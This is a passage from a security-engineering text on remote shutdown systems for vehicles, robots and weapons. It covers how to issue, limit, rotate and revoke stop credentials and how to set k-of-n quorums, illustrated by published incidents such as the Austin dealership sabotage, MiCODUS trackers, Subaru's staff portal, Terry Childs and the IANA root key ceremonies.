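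Using such a shutdown would also reveal it to other customers. If an exporter has sold drones to ten countries and disables those of one, the other nine will wonder whether theirs can be disabled too. They may search the electronics, remove the receivers or buy elsewhere, and the exporter has no easy way to prove that the remaining drones have no hidden shutdown. Suspicion alone harms exporters, as the dispute over hidden access in imported products shows. Once customers know of one hidden shutdown, they may mistake even an ordinary breakdown for sabotage.

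Hidden shutdowns are also worse as safety equipment. Crews who don't know about one can't practise with it or tell a false stop from an engine fault. If they find it, they may disconnect the antenna and lose a shutdown they would want in an emergency. Anyone who sells a machine to others, or puts people inside it, should therefore disclose that it has a remote shutdown and who can use it. An army has a better case for hiding the shutdowns in its own uncrewed weapons from an enemy, provided that it tells its own crews. Thousands of soldiers would then know about them, so the army should expect the enemy to find out eventually.

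The table applies these arguments to a typical system.

| Item | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the shutdown, and who may order it | Publish, except for some uncrewed weapons | Deters theft and lets owners and passengers object |
| What the machine does after a stop | Publish for cars and robots; restrict for weapons | Other road users and rescuers need to know; an enemy could exploit it |
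| Cipher and message design | Publish for civilian fleets; restrict for nuclear locks, but assume that the enemy knows them | Outside experts can find mistakes before thousands of machines depend on them |
| Circuit drawings and source code | Restrict to the manufacturer and independent reviewers | A thief gains some help, but reviewers need the full design |
| A flaw without a repair | Restrict until an agreed deadline, then publish without a recipe for attack | Gives manufacturers time, but not 13 years |
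| Alarm thresholds and the way staff verify callers | Restrict to the staff who use them | An attacker could plan around them |
| Area and time limits of a weapon in flight | Keep secret until the mission ends | An enemy could wait them out |
| Keys, passwords and unlock codes | Keep secret, and replace after any suspected leak | They are the credential itself |

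## Issuing credentials, and what happens when too many people hold them

A key stays secret only if everyone who holds it keeps it secret. Suppose each holder of a stop credential has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing it, lending it or misusing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is about 5 per cent with five holders, 40 per cent with 50 and 95 per cent with 300. The head of PayTeck, an American company that sells remote immobilisers to car dealers, told F&I Magazine that some dealers give the login to hundreds of employees.

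An owner can reduce the number of credential holders, or reduce what each credential can do and how long it works. Both depend on choices made at every step from creating a credential to destroying it.

### Creating the key

*Denying Hackers* (Peters, 2021) describes a survey by Mcity, a vehicle research centre at the University of Michigan, which found that some carmakers generated their cars' keys themselves and others left it to their suppliers. A carmaker might depend on as many as 20 suppliers, who also served its competitors, and the industry had no standard way to pass keys between companies. Every company that handles a stop key can leak it, so the company that will send the stop commands should generate the key itself. The supplier of the receiver can test its product with a temporary key.

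That company also has to choose between one key for the whole fleet and a separate key for each vehicle. It can avoid storing thousands of separate keys by deriving each one from a master key, which stays inside a hardware security module. The module computes a vehicle's key by feeding the master key and the vehicle's number into a one-way function, such as one that computes message authentication codes. Nobody can feasibly use one vehicle's key to work out the master key or another vehicle's key. When the company needs to stop a vehicle, the module computes that vehicle's key again, uses it to make the authentication tag for the command, and erases the key.

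The table compares the options for a fleet of 10,000 vehicles.

| How the company makes the keys | Vehicles a thief can command after taking one apart | Vehicles exposed if the company's central secret leaks |
|---|---|---|
| One fleet key | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Keys derived from a master key | 1 | 10,000 |
| Random keys stored in a database | 1 | As many as the thief copied |
| Digital signatures | None | 10,000 |

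Suppose a thief has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of extracting the key from any given vehicle in a fleet of 10,000. With a fleet key, there is a 63 per cent chance each year that at least one extraction succeeds and exposes the whole fleet. With derived keys, the thief exposes an average of one vehicle a year.

Derived keys still leave the master key as a single point of failure. The company can limit the damage by using ten master keys, each for 1,000 vehicles. It should also include a version number in the calculation. Otherwise, the module would compute the same key again after a leak unless the company changed the vehicle's number or the master key.

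KARR, a car security system sold mostly in Southern California, shows how hard it is to replace a fleet key. Dealers install the devices under the dashboard so that cars can be locked and unlocked by phone and thieves can't start them. All the devices relied on the same key, and at least 2.2 million cars were vulnerable, according to UC San Diego Today's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers*. An attacker could extract the key from the phone app, according to Jalopnik's *Aftermarket Anti-Theft Device Owners Don't Know How Vulnerable They Are To Hacking*. In a car park, UC San Diego researchers set off the horns and lights of a group of cars at once with one button.

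The system works over Bluetooth, so an attacker has to come within about five yards. The attacker can keep a parked car from starting but cannot stop a running engine. The maker told Popular Science (*2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors*) that the risk was low under real-world conditions and that it had not seen anyone use the flaw to break into or steal a car. The short range supports the claim of low risk, since nobody could disable two million cars from a distance.

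Repairing the flaw was still slow. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, write that they reported it on 21 January 2025 and that the maker released an update for all affected cars on 20 July 2026, 18 months later. Each owner has to install the update by hand, and many don't know they have the device. Even if nine in ten owners installed it, 220,000 cars would remain vulnerable. Yu and colleagues found robust security in three of the six systems they studied, so the weakness can be avoided in systems that control a car by phone.

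### Loading the key into the machine

A company can load keys at the factory or when a machine enters service. Factory loading is cheaper, because one guarded workstation can serve the whole production line. Loading keys when the machine enters service keeps live keys away from the factory and its suppliers, but more technicians then need the loading equipment. A large robotaxi company can reasonably load keys at its own depots. A company that sells single machines to the public practically has to load them at the factory.

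Whoever loads the live keys must also make sure test credentials no longer work. In 2026 the security researchers Shubham Shah and Sam Curry found administrator credentials in the Android app that a carmaker gave to every customer. According to iTnews' *Admin creds left in carmaker app opened doors to vehicles*, the credentials were meant for a test system but also worked on the live one. Combined with other flaws, the credentials let the researchers unlock, start and stop cars remotely.

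Default passwords create the same problem, and an owner can't always fix it. Yarbo sells robots that mow lawns and clear snow. Information Age reported that a German hacker, Andreas Makris, could take control of more than 11,000 of them because they all had the same root password, which gives full control of a machine's computer. If an owner changed the password, the next software update changed it back. An attacker could also re-arm the mower after someone had pressed its emergency stop, according to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026). An emergency stop that can be released only at the machine would prevent this.

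### Issuing credentials to people

A shared login is convenient in an emergency, since anyone on duty can use it and a temporary worker needs no account. But if 30 people share a password and one leaves each month, the company has to give the other 29 a new password every month. With individual logins, it only has to close the account of the person who left.

Resetting a forgotten password also issues a credential, so it needs checks as strict as those for issuing the first one. Creating an account needs even stricter checks. DEF CON's *Unexpected Connections* (2025) describes a flaw in a leading carmaker's dealer platform that let an outsider create a national administrator account, a type the carmaker had reserved for a few corporate users.

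### Checking what each holder may do

Authentication checks who sent a command, and authorisation checks whether that person may send that command to that machine. A system that only authenticates can give every customer control of the whole fleet.

The software engineer Sammy Azdoufal discovered such a flaw in February 2026 while trying to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. He extracted the security token that proved he owned the vacuum, and DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026). The token was genuine, but according to DroneXL (2026), the server did not limit which machines' messages the token's holder could reach.

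DJI fixed that flaw with two automatic updates, on 8 and 10 February, that required nothing from customers. Authorisation rules are easy to change when they sit on a server. Each machine should still check the key on board, because otherwise an attacker who gets past the server can command every machine.

### Recording commands and replacing keys

The log should record who ordered each stop, when, for which machine and why, and whether the machine stopped. It should also record refused commands, since a run of refusals may be the first sign of an attack. People who can send stop commands should not be able to edit the log, so the company should keep it on a separate system with its own administrators.

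Replacing keys on a schedule, which engineers call rotation, limits how long a thief can use a key whose theft nobody has noticed. If thefts happen at random times, a stolen key works for an average of six months with yearly rotation and about 15 days with monthly rotation.

Frequent key rotation also creates more chances for a stop command to fail. If 0.5 per cent of a 10,000-car fleet is out of contact on the day of the change, 50 cars keep the old key. If the company has deleted that key, it can't stop them. It should keep the old key until every car has confirmed the new one, and send someone to find any car that stays out of contact for long. If the company knows a key has been stolen, it can't safely use that key to encrypt the new one, because the thief could decrypt it. The car needs a separate key for such updates, or a visit from a technician.

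### Revoking and destroying credentials

When a company closes a login on its server, the change can take effect at the next command. A credential that the machine checks by itself, such as a key in a handset, is harder to revoke because the revocation has to reach the machine. A machine out of contact will go on accepting a stolen handset. If the key has an expiry date, the machine will stop accepting it then, provided the machine has a reliable clock.

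Companies also forget to revoke credentials when employees leave. Suppose 200 people at a company hold logins, 40 of them leave each year, and the company takes 30 days on average to close an account. At any moment, about three former employees can still stop its vehicles. Linking accounts to the payroll, so that each account closes the day its holder leaves the payroll, would cut that number to almost zero.

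At the end of a machine's life, the owner should erase its keys and any copies in backups. A sale needs the same care, because the previous owner may still have the app. Dealers didn't take this care with KARR devices. If a car buyer declined to pay for the system, the dealer left it installed with its radio on, so the car was vulnerable even though the buyer got no service. Removing the device means opening the dashboard and cutting wires. A dealer who doesn't want to pay for that should at least disconnect it from the ignition.

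### The dismissed employee in Austin

Texas Auto Center, a car dealership in Austin, fitted its cars with PayTeck devices that could block the starter if a buyer fell behind on payments, and sound the horn to help repossession agents find a hidden car. In February 2010, employees noticed strange changes in the business records, which listed the dead rapper Tupac Shakur as the buyer of a 2009 vehicle. Customers then began to call because their cars would not start or the horns would not stop. The dealership at first suspected mechanical faults. Carlton (2010) reported in *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* that more than 100 cars were affected and that some owners missed work and had to pay for tow trucks.

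Police arrested a 20-year-old man whom the dealership had dismissed, and charged him with breaching computer security. They said he had used a former colleague's password. Infosecurity Magazine's *Disgruntled employee accused of remotely disabling over 100 cars* reports that the dealership had closed his own account when he left, and that it had 1,100 customers in the system. Cluley's *Remote hacker immobilises over 100 cars* reports that the trouble lasted five days, until the dealership reset every employee's password.

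The dealership had closed his account, but he could still log in because he knew a colleague's password. Requiring a physical token as well as a password would probably have kept him out, because he could not have taken a colleague's token home unnoticed.

The system also gave an ordinary login access to far more cars than the job required. With a limit of five blocked starters per login per day, an intruder with one login could have disabled at most 25 cars in five days. The server could also have refused to block the cars of customers whose payments were up to date. But the intruder could alter customers' records, so this check would have worked only with payment data that the login could not change.

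The log limited the damage because PayTeck could give the dealership a list of the commands to reverse. Its records also helped the police identify a suspect. Login records alone would have pointed to the colleague, but the police traced the sabotage to the suspect's computer, so the company had evidently also recorded where the commands came from.

### The built-in key in MiCODUS trackers

The MV720, made by the Chinese company MiCODUS, is a tracker wired into a vehicle that can report the vehicle's position and cut off its fuel. The security company Bitsight examined it in late 2021, and *Critical Vulnerabilities Discovered in Popular Automotive GPS Tracking Device (MiCODUS MV720)* (2022) describes a single key, stored in the Android app, that worked for every user. Anyone who extracted it could send commands to any of these trackers as though they came from the owner's phone.

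The key was flawed from the start because there was only one, so MiCODUS could not revoke it without also shutting out everyone who had not yet updated the app.

The trackers also shipped with the default password 123456, and the setup did not require owners to change it. Bitsight tested 1,000 randomly chosen devices and found that 945 still used it. Device numbers ran in sequence, and the server did not appear to limit attempts. At ten attempts a second, an attacker could try the default password on a million device numbers in 28 hours. Owners who changed the password were still vulnerable because some commands did not require one.

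MiCODUS said 1.5 million of its trackers were in use, but that figure covers all its models, and Bitsight could not determine how many were MV720s. The customers Bitsight identified included a South American country's military and a nuclear power plant operator. Bitsight first contacted MiCODUS in September 2021. It and CISA published the flaws together in July 2022, after neither could get the company to engage. An update to CISA's *MiCODUS MV720 GPS tracker (Update A)* (2022) says that MiCODUS has reportedly fixed the flaws and that CISA knew of no public tools for attacking them.

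### Subaru's staff portal

Subaru protected its customers' logins well but not its employees'. In *Hacking Subaru*, Curry describes looking for a flaw in the customer app in November 2024 and finding none. He and Shah then found the website that employees used to manage Starlink, Subaru's connected-car service. Its password reset accepted a new password for any employee's email address without confirming that the employee had asked for it. The site then required a second proof of identity, but enforced this only with a window in the browser, and it worked normally once the researchers removed the window.

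The employee's account could reach practically any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. It could start, stop, lock and unlock cars, though Curry does not claim it could stop a moving car. The researchers tested it with a friend's permission, using her number plate to add themselves as users of her car and then unlocking it. She received no message about either step.

Subaru fixed the reset within a day, and Curry writes that nobody had exploited it maliciously. The wide reach of staff accounts is harder to fix. Curry points out that an 18-year-old employee in Texas could look up the billing details of a car in California without raising any alarm, because this was part of their job. Employees who help customers by phone need to be able to find any customer's car, but they don't need to be able to command it without the customer's consent. Subaru could have required customers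 to approve each new user in the app, with a slower procedure for those who had lost their phones.

Shah and Curry found a similar weakness at two other car brands in early 2026 and published it in November. The brands' login servers still accepted the default username and password, both "admin", which let the researchers take over any customer's account on those servers, according to Cybernews' *Two carmakers hacked using default “admin” password*. They unlocked and started a test car, then stopped its engine, while the owner stood beside it. Both carmakers fixed the flaw about two hours after hearing of it.

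The owner might also have received no warning of the attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*, the owner's app stayed logged in after the researchers changed the account's password, and they could divert its notifications from the owner's phone. Companies should therefore send security alerts to both the old and new addresses for some days after any change.

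Central accounts can also reach emergency vehicles. Sims reports in *Security researchers find serious vulnerabilities in multiple auto companies and emergency vehicles* that Curry's team obtained an administrator account at Spireon, whose systems managed more than 15 million devices, most of them in vehicles. The account could disable ignitions and send commands to whole fleets, including police cars and ambulances.

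Such weaknesses are common outside the car itself. Swedish researchers catalogued 413 software flaws in connected vehicles from January 2022 to September 2024, and 36 per cent were in apps, web portals and cloud services, the largest share of any category, according to Centrum.cz's *Hackeři už nepotřebují ani vstát z gauče, aby vám ukradli auto*. Where people found flaws depends partly on where they looked, but the figure suggests that an owner who checks only the car and its radio link will miss a large part of the problem.

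### How to recognise excess access

An owner can find excess access before anyone abuses it. Shared logins are the easiest to spot because the log shows the same account active in two places at once, or around the clock. The owner can find former employees whose accounts still work by comparing the list of accounts with the payroll. The check should also cover contractors and suppliers, who aren't on the payroll and are easy to forget.

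Commands that nobody can attribute are a more serious sign. An auditor can pick 30 stop commands at random and ask who sent each one and why. If one command in ten has no good explanation, a sample of 30 will include at least one 96 per cent of the time. The auditor should speak to the people named, because a log entry shows only whose login someone used.

Unused access is worth counting too. If 300 people can stop a vehicle and only 20 have done so in the past two years, most of the other 280 probably don't need the power. Some may need it for emergencies, such as a night supervisor who has never stopped a car but may be the only person awake when one has to stop. The owner should therefore ask before removing anyone's access.

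### Limiting access without delaying a stop

The usual remedies are individual credentials that expire quickly, limits on how many machines one command can reach, and alerts on mass commands. The objection to all of them is that they add steps, which delay an emergency stop. At 13 m/s, a car travels 260 metres in the 20 seconds a remote assistant spends typing a password and a code.

Most of the delay from individual credentials is avoidable. An assistant can log in with a password and a token at the start of a shift, and then stop a car with one press of the button. The session should end when the assistant removes the token from the desk. The remaining risk is that someone who needs to stop a car has no token, which becomes more likely as the company issues fewer of them.

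A short validity period could leave an assistant with an expired credential during an outage. Renewing early solves this. If a credential lasts 12 hours and the system renews it every six, every assistant on duty has at least six hours left when the renewal server fails. The company should choose a validity period at least twice as long as the longest outage it expects.

Limits on how many cars one person can stop are harder to reconcile with emergencies. An assistant normally deals with one car at a time, so a limit of five stops an hour would rarely get in the way. But if a faulty update made all 10,000 cars ignore red lights, 40 assistants with that limit would need 50 hours to stop them. The company therefore needs a separate command for the whole fleet, with its own credential and far fewer holders. It may also require two people to approve the command.

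The fleet command can still limit the damage from a mistake or a theft by stopping the cars in waves. For example, the first wave could stop ten cars, and a new wave every ten seconds could stop twice as many as the one before.

| Time since the order | Cars ordered to stop so far |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10 |
| 30 seconds | 150 |
| 60 seconds | 1,270 |
| 90 seconds | 10,000 |

An alert goes to several supervisors with the first wave. If one of them cancels a false order after 45 seconds, 310 of the fleet's 10,000 cars have received it, which is still three times as many as stopped in Wuhan. In a real emergency, the average car would keep driving for 80 seconds after the order. That delay is tolerable for a fault that might cause a crash somewhere in the fleet within the next hour, but it is too long if cars are already hitting people, so the holders of the fleet credential need a way to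 skip the waves.

Alerts don't delay a stop, because the system can send them while it carries out the command. But people stop reading alerts when nearly all of them are routine, so a supervisor who receives 50 a day will probably miss the one that matters. The threshold should be high enough that an alert is unusual. Whoever receives an alert should be able to suspend the login immediately. Suspending the login should not release the cars it has already stopped, since some of those stops may have been genuine.

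Unlocking a car or adding a new user can usually wait a minute for a second check, so the owner can apply stricter limits to these actions. The KARR researchers suggest requiring someone to press a button inside the car before it accepts a new phone. That would barely inconvenience an owner and would keep an attacker outside the car from pairing a phone with it.

The company also has to decide what happens when the software that enforces the limits fails. Refusing every command would make stops fail across the fleet, while allowing every command would give attackers a reason to crash the software. The company should have the system keep passing stops for single cars, which do limited harm if they are false, but refuse releases and fleet-wide commands until the software works again. Holders of the fleet credential would then need a way to reach the cars without the failed software.

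## Too few holders, and how to set a quorum

A credential with a single holder is hard to steal, but nobody can use it while that person is away, ill or unwilling. In July 2008 San Francisco could not administer its computer network for 12 days because one engineer, Terry Childs, withheld the passwords. In November 2025 a leading association of cryptographers threw out an election because one of three people had lost a key.

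### The engineer who kept the passwords

Childs was the principal engineer of FiberWAN, a network that served more than 65 city departments. FindLaw's *The People v. Terry Childs*, the ruling on his appeal, describes how he became its only administrator. His assistant, Glacier Ybanez, had the password at first. When Ybanez returned in spring 2007 after months on another project, the passwords had changed, and Childs would not share the new ones. That May a department had trouble reaching a state database while Childs was away without his phone or laptop, and Ybanez could not log in to fix it.

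Their manager, Herbert Tong, knew that the network depended on one man. Tong put off confronting Childs for fear that he would work less, and assumed that the equipment's password recovery feature would let a new administrator in if necessary. Childs later disabled that feature on the departments' equipment. On the core equipment, he kept the settings only in memory that loses its contents without power, so trying to recover the password would have erased them.

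On 9 July 2008 the city reassigned Childs and asked for the passwords, and he gave wrong ones. Police arrested him three days later. On 21 July he gave the right ones to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, through his lawyer. The network never went down, as Childs argued in his defence, but for 12 days the city could not repair it, change it or connect new departments. It also postponed maintenance on the data centre's power supply, because switching off the power might have erased the settings. Consultants and staff time cost $866,000. A jury convicted Childs of disrupting or denying computer services to an authorised user, and the court sentenced him to four years in prison.

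Childs said he was protecting the network from managers who were careless about security. That is a reason to keep the group of administrators small. But with only Childs in the group, an accident to him would have locked the city out just as his refusal did.

### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) used the electronic voting system Helios to fill seven posts in the autumn of 2025. Three trustees each held a private key, and Helios could decrypt the result only if all three contributed. Turner reported in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that voting closed on 16 November and two trustees contributed, but the third had irretrievably lost his key. The IACR voided the election and started a new one on 21 November with the same candidates.

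Because decryption required all three trustees, no two of them could secretly read the ballots. As heise online's *WTF* observed, the cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. They have since changed the rule to require only two of the three, and promised written procedures for trustees. Commenters on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) pointed out that two trustees could now collude, and one proposed requiring three of five.

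Requiring three of five trustees would have been better than requiring three of three or two of three. If each trustee has a 1 per cent chance of losing their key during an election, about 3 per cent of elections fail under three of three, 0.03 per cent under two of three, and 0.001 per cent under three of five. With three of five, it would still take three dishonest trustees to read the ballots, although five trustees can form ten different groups of three.

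Engineers call such a rule a quorum and write it as k of n, meaning that any k of the n credential holders can together issue a valid command. San Francisco's network in effect had a one-of-one quorum, so it had no protection if Childs misused his access or was absent.

### Splitting a key

Cutting a key into pieces is a poor way to set up a quorum, because every piece is needed and each one reveals part of the key. This was the case with the nuclear locks whose two holders each knew half the code. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while a single point leaves its slope unknown.

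Suppose the secret is 9, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic uses a clock with 17 hours, numbered 0 to 16, so that 19 counts as 2. The owner picks a random slope, say 5, and calculates 9 + 5x for each holder, where x is the holder's number.

| Holder (x) | 9 + 5x | Share on the 17-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 19 | 2 |
| 3 | 24 | 7 |

If holders 1 and 2 combine their shares, they can count five steps from 14 to 2 on this clock (15, 16, 0, 1, 2), so the slope is 5. Subtracting the slope from holder 1's share gives the secret, 14 − 5 = 9. Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret fits a share of 14 with some slope. For example, a secret of 9 would need a slope of 5, and a secret of 10 would need a slope of 4.

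For a quorum of three, the owner uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a quorum of k needs a polynomial of degree k − 1. A real system replaces 17 with a prime number larger than the key.

*DNSSEC Key Restore* (Obser and Pels, 2025) describes secret sharing as the usual compromise for backing up a key that must not leave its hardware security module. The module splits the key internally, and the pieces go to several holders. If the module later fails, the holders can restore the key, provided enough of them combine their pieces.

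Splitting a key into shares is weakest when the shares are combined, because whoever controls the computer that combines them can copy the whole key and never need the holders again. That risk is tolerable for a backup that someone restores once in ten years under supervision, but it is a serious flaw for a fleet's stop key, which the holders would have to rebuild for every stop.

Threshold signatures remove this weakness because nobody ever assembles the key. Each holder computes a partial signature from the command and their own share of the key. A computer combines these into one ordinary signature, which the vehicle or weapon checks with one public key.

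A toy version shows why this can work. Suppose the signature is the secret times the command's number, so the signature for command 4 is 9 × 4 = 36, or 2 on the clock. In the example above, the secret equals twice holder 1's share minus holder 2's share (28 − 2 = 26, or 9). Holder 1 sends 2 × 14 × 4 = 112, or 10 on the clock, and holder 2 sends −2 × 4 = −8, or 9. These add up to 19, or 2, which gives the right signature without either holder sending their share. Anyone could undo this multiplication and find the secret, so real schemes use operations that nobody can feasibly reverse.

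The same idea works for decryption. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) describe schemes in which any group one short of the quorum learns nothing about the message. They also note that NIST is working on standards for threshold methods. Some threshold systems are already in use, such as the European signing service Smart-ID (Snetkov, Vakarjuk and Laud, 2025).

In a simpler design, k holders each sign the command and the machine counts the signatures. The record shows who signed, but every machine needs every holder's public key and an update whenever a holder leaves. A threshold signature suits a large fleet better because the machines can keep one public key while the holders change.

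### The chances of a failed stop and a false stop

Let p be the chance that a holder is reachable and willing to act when someone needs a stop. Let q be the chance that, within a year, the holder turns dishonest or a thief gets the credential. If the holders are independent of one another, the chance that at least k of n are reachable is

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to i = n,

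where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. The chance that at least k are compromised is the same sum with q in place of p:

Σ C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to i = n.

Suppose there are five holders, each reachable 90 per cent of the time and each with a 1 per cent chance of being compromised. A two-of-five rule fails if no holder is reachable (0.1⁵ = 0.00001) or only one is (5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00045), so it works 99.954 per cent of the time.

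| Rule | Enough holders reachable | Enough holders compromised within a year |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.999% | 4.9% |
| Two of five | 99.95% | 0.098% |
| Three of five | 99.1% | 0.001% |
| Four of five | 91.9% | 1 in 20 million |
| Five of five | 59% | 1 in 10 billion |

These figures quantify the dilemma that Cotter described for nuclear unlock codes. Requiring two holders instead of one makes a false stop 50 times less likely, and only about one genuine order in 2,200 would fail to get a quorum. If all five were required, two in five genuine orders would fail to get one.

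Adding holders can improve both figures. With three of seven, enough people are reachable 99.98 per cent of the time, and the chance that enough are compromised is 0.003 per cent. Both figures are better than for two of five, but there are two more people to train, equip and eventually replace.

A larger quorum also takes longer to assemble. Suppose all five holders are reachable and each takes two minutes on average to answer, with a constant chance of answering each second. On average, the first answer then comes after 24 seconds, the second after 54 and the third after 94. A robotaxi travelling at 13 m/s covers 390 metres between the first and second answers.

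### When one cause affects several holders

These figures are far too optimistic if a single event can put several holders out of reach. Suppose all five work in one building, and a power cut, an evacuation or a telephone fault makes everyone there unreachable 1 per cent of the time. Even a quorum of one out of five then fails 1 per cent of the time, a thousand times as often as before.

Thieves can also get credentials from several holders at once through phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving their credentials away. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a well-made phishing campaign reaches all five holders, and that each holder has an even chance of falling for it. Suppose also that each holder has a 0.5 per cent chance a year of being compromised in some other way. Each holder's total risk is then still about 1 per cent a year.

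| Rule | Enough reachable, with one shared building | Enough compromised within a year, with a possible campaign |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Two of five | 99.0% | 0.84% |
| Three of five | 98.2% | 0.50% |
| Four of five | 90.9% | 0.19% |
| Five of five | 58.5% | 0.03% |

If the quorum is one of five holders, the risk of a false stop falls a little, because the same number of thefts is concentrated in fewer years. If it is three of five, the risk rises about 500-fold, to one in 200, because two more signatures give little protection when the same trick works on every holder.

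Choosing the holders well therefore matters as much as choosing k. No single building, employer or telephone network should account for more than n − k of them, or its failure would block the quorum. Nor should any account for k or more, or a break-in there could produce a valid command. A three-of-five quorum can therefore have at most two holders who share a building, employer or network, while the second limit means that no two holders in a two-of-five quorum can share one. Physical tokens that check which website is asking for a login resist phishing, though five tokens of the same make could share a flaw.

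The time of day can also make several holders unavailable at once. If each holder answers only half the time at three in the morning, a two-of-five quorum can be reached 81 per cent of the time instead of 99.95 per cent. A company that runs cars all night therefore needs holders on the night shift. The emergency may also keep holders busy, as a citywide power cut can do to a robotaxi company's remote staff.

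### Choosing the quorum from the costs

The right quorum depends on how often people need the command and how much each kind of error costs. Let D be the number of times a year that someone needs it, F the cost of failing to carry it out, and S the cost of a false command. The expected cost per year is

D × F × (chance that too few holders are reachable) + S × (chance that enough are compromised).

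Raising the quorum from k to k + 1 has two effects. It loses the genuine orders for which exactly k holders are reachable, and it prevents the false ones for which exactly k are compromised. In both cases there are C(n, k) ways to choose the k people, so that number cancels out. The higher quorum is worthwhile if

D × F ÷ S is less than (q/p)ᵏ × ((1 − q)/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

With the five holders from the first table, q/p is 1/90 and (1 − q)/(1 − p) is 9.9. Raising the quorum from one holder to two is therefore worthwhile if D × F ÷ S is below 9.9⁴ ÷ 90, or about 107. The other boundaries are calculated the same way.

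| D × F ÷ S | Cheapest rule |
|---|---|
| Above 107 | One of five |
| 0.12 to 107 | Two of five |
| 0.00013 to 0.12 | Three of five |
| Below 0.00013 | Four of five, or all five in extreme cases |

Nobody knows these losses exactly, but the bands are wide enough that an estimate wrong by a factor of ten often still leads to the same rule. The band for two of five, for example, spans a factor of almost 900. Shared causes move the boundaries. The phishing campaign above raises the boundary between requiring two holders and requiring three from 0.12 to about 0.4, because a third signature now prevents more false commands.

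Stopping a single car should require only one person. Suppose a company needs 1,000 such stops a year, and a failed stop does ten times as much harm as a needless one. A thief with a stolen login could stop 50 cars before anyone suspended it, so S is 50 needless stops. D × F ÷ S is 1,000 × 10 ÷ 50, or 200.

Stopping the whole fleet is different because people rarely need to do it. If the need arises once in ten years, and failing to stop a dangerous fleet does ten times as much harm as stopping a healthy one, the ratio is 1 and two of five is best. Anything that reduces the harm of a false fleet stop, such as sending the order in waves that a supervisor can cancel, raises the ratio and makes a smaller quorum more acceptable.

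Restarting a stopped fleet calls for even more people, because a wrong restart may set faulty cars moving among people who have stepped into the road, while a late one prolongs a traffic jam. If a wrong restart is 100 times as harmful as a late one, and the fleet needs a restart once in ten years, the ratio is 0.001 and the best quorum is three of five. A restart can also wait for an hour or two. If that makes each holder reachable 99 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives four of five, and the quorum can still be assembled 99.9 per cent of the time.

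Releasing a weapon should clearly take more people than calling off an attack, even though any price put on a wrongful strike would be little better than a guess. One person must be able to call off an attack, because the operator of a diving munition may have about four seconds, too little time to consult anyone. Releasing a weapon to attack should normally take at least two people, since nobody can undo a strike. A system that shoots down incoming missiles must fire too quickly for two people to approve each shot, so they should approve its use beforehand, for a limited area and a few hours.

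A second signature helps prevent mistakes only if the second holder considers the command before signing. A holder who approves whatever a colleague asks for still makes a stolen credential less useful, but won't catch a colleague who has misread the situation. The request should therefore show each holder what the command will do, how many machines it will affect and why it is being sent.

### The key holders of the internet's root zone

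The domain name system (DNS) translates website names into numerical addresses. The root zone, at the top of the system, lists the servers responsible for endings such as .com. Digital signatures protect this list, and all of them depend on one key. Thieves who obtained the key could use it to help pass off false addresses as genuine. IANA, the part of the internet organisation ICANN that looks after the root zone, uses quorums to protect the key and publishes its procedures.

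IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets two quorums. Two sites, in Virginia and California, have seven crypto officers each, and using the key takes three of the seven at a site. Restoring the key from a backup after every module has failed takes five of seven other people, each of whom holds a share of the key that encrypts the backup. The scheme has 21 holders in all. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists their names and countries, along with those of 12 substitutes. None of them may be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the zone, and the policy requires them to come from separate organisations.

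If these holders were as reachable and as honest as the five in the example, a three-of-seven quorum would be available 99.98 per cent of the time and have a 1 in 29,000 chance of compromise within a year. For a five-of-seven quorum, the figures would be 97.4 per cent and 1 in 480 million. The stricter rule suits key recovery because IANA has never published a case where recovery was needed, and because five dishonest holders with a stolen backup could rebuild the key on their own equipment, away from the cameras.

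Each officer holds a metal key to a deposit box at the site, not any part of the cryptographic key. The box contains a smartcard that helps to activate the hardware security module. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which is printed in the public policy. IANA does not rely on the PIN for protection, though it looks as careless as the eight zeros that Blair reported for the Minuteman missiles. It relies on the safes, the boxes and the rule that enough officers must stay in the room while the module is active.

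According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, the officers usually meet four times a year, and each ceremony produces three months' worth of signatures. Ondřej Filip, one of the officers, adds in his slides that the ceremonies alternate between the two coasts and that IANA records all of them on video.

Two incidents in 2020 exposed causes of failure that the quorum did not cover. In one, routine maintenance on 11 February, the day before a ceremony in California, revealed a faulty security mechanism on a safe (IANA, *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). Even all seven officers together could not have used the equipment inside. Davies's *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020) announced that technicians had worked on the safe from Friday morning and were fitting a new lock by Saturday. The ceremony took place four days late.

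Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explained that IANA had spread them around the world to reduce risk, and that this was now the main difficulty. IANA listed the United States as the country of only two of the 14 officers then serving, and a ceremony needs three. Spreading the officers out meant that a fire in one city was unlikely to affect more than one or two of them, but it also made nearly all of them dependent on international flights.

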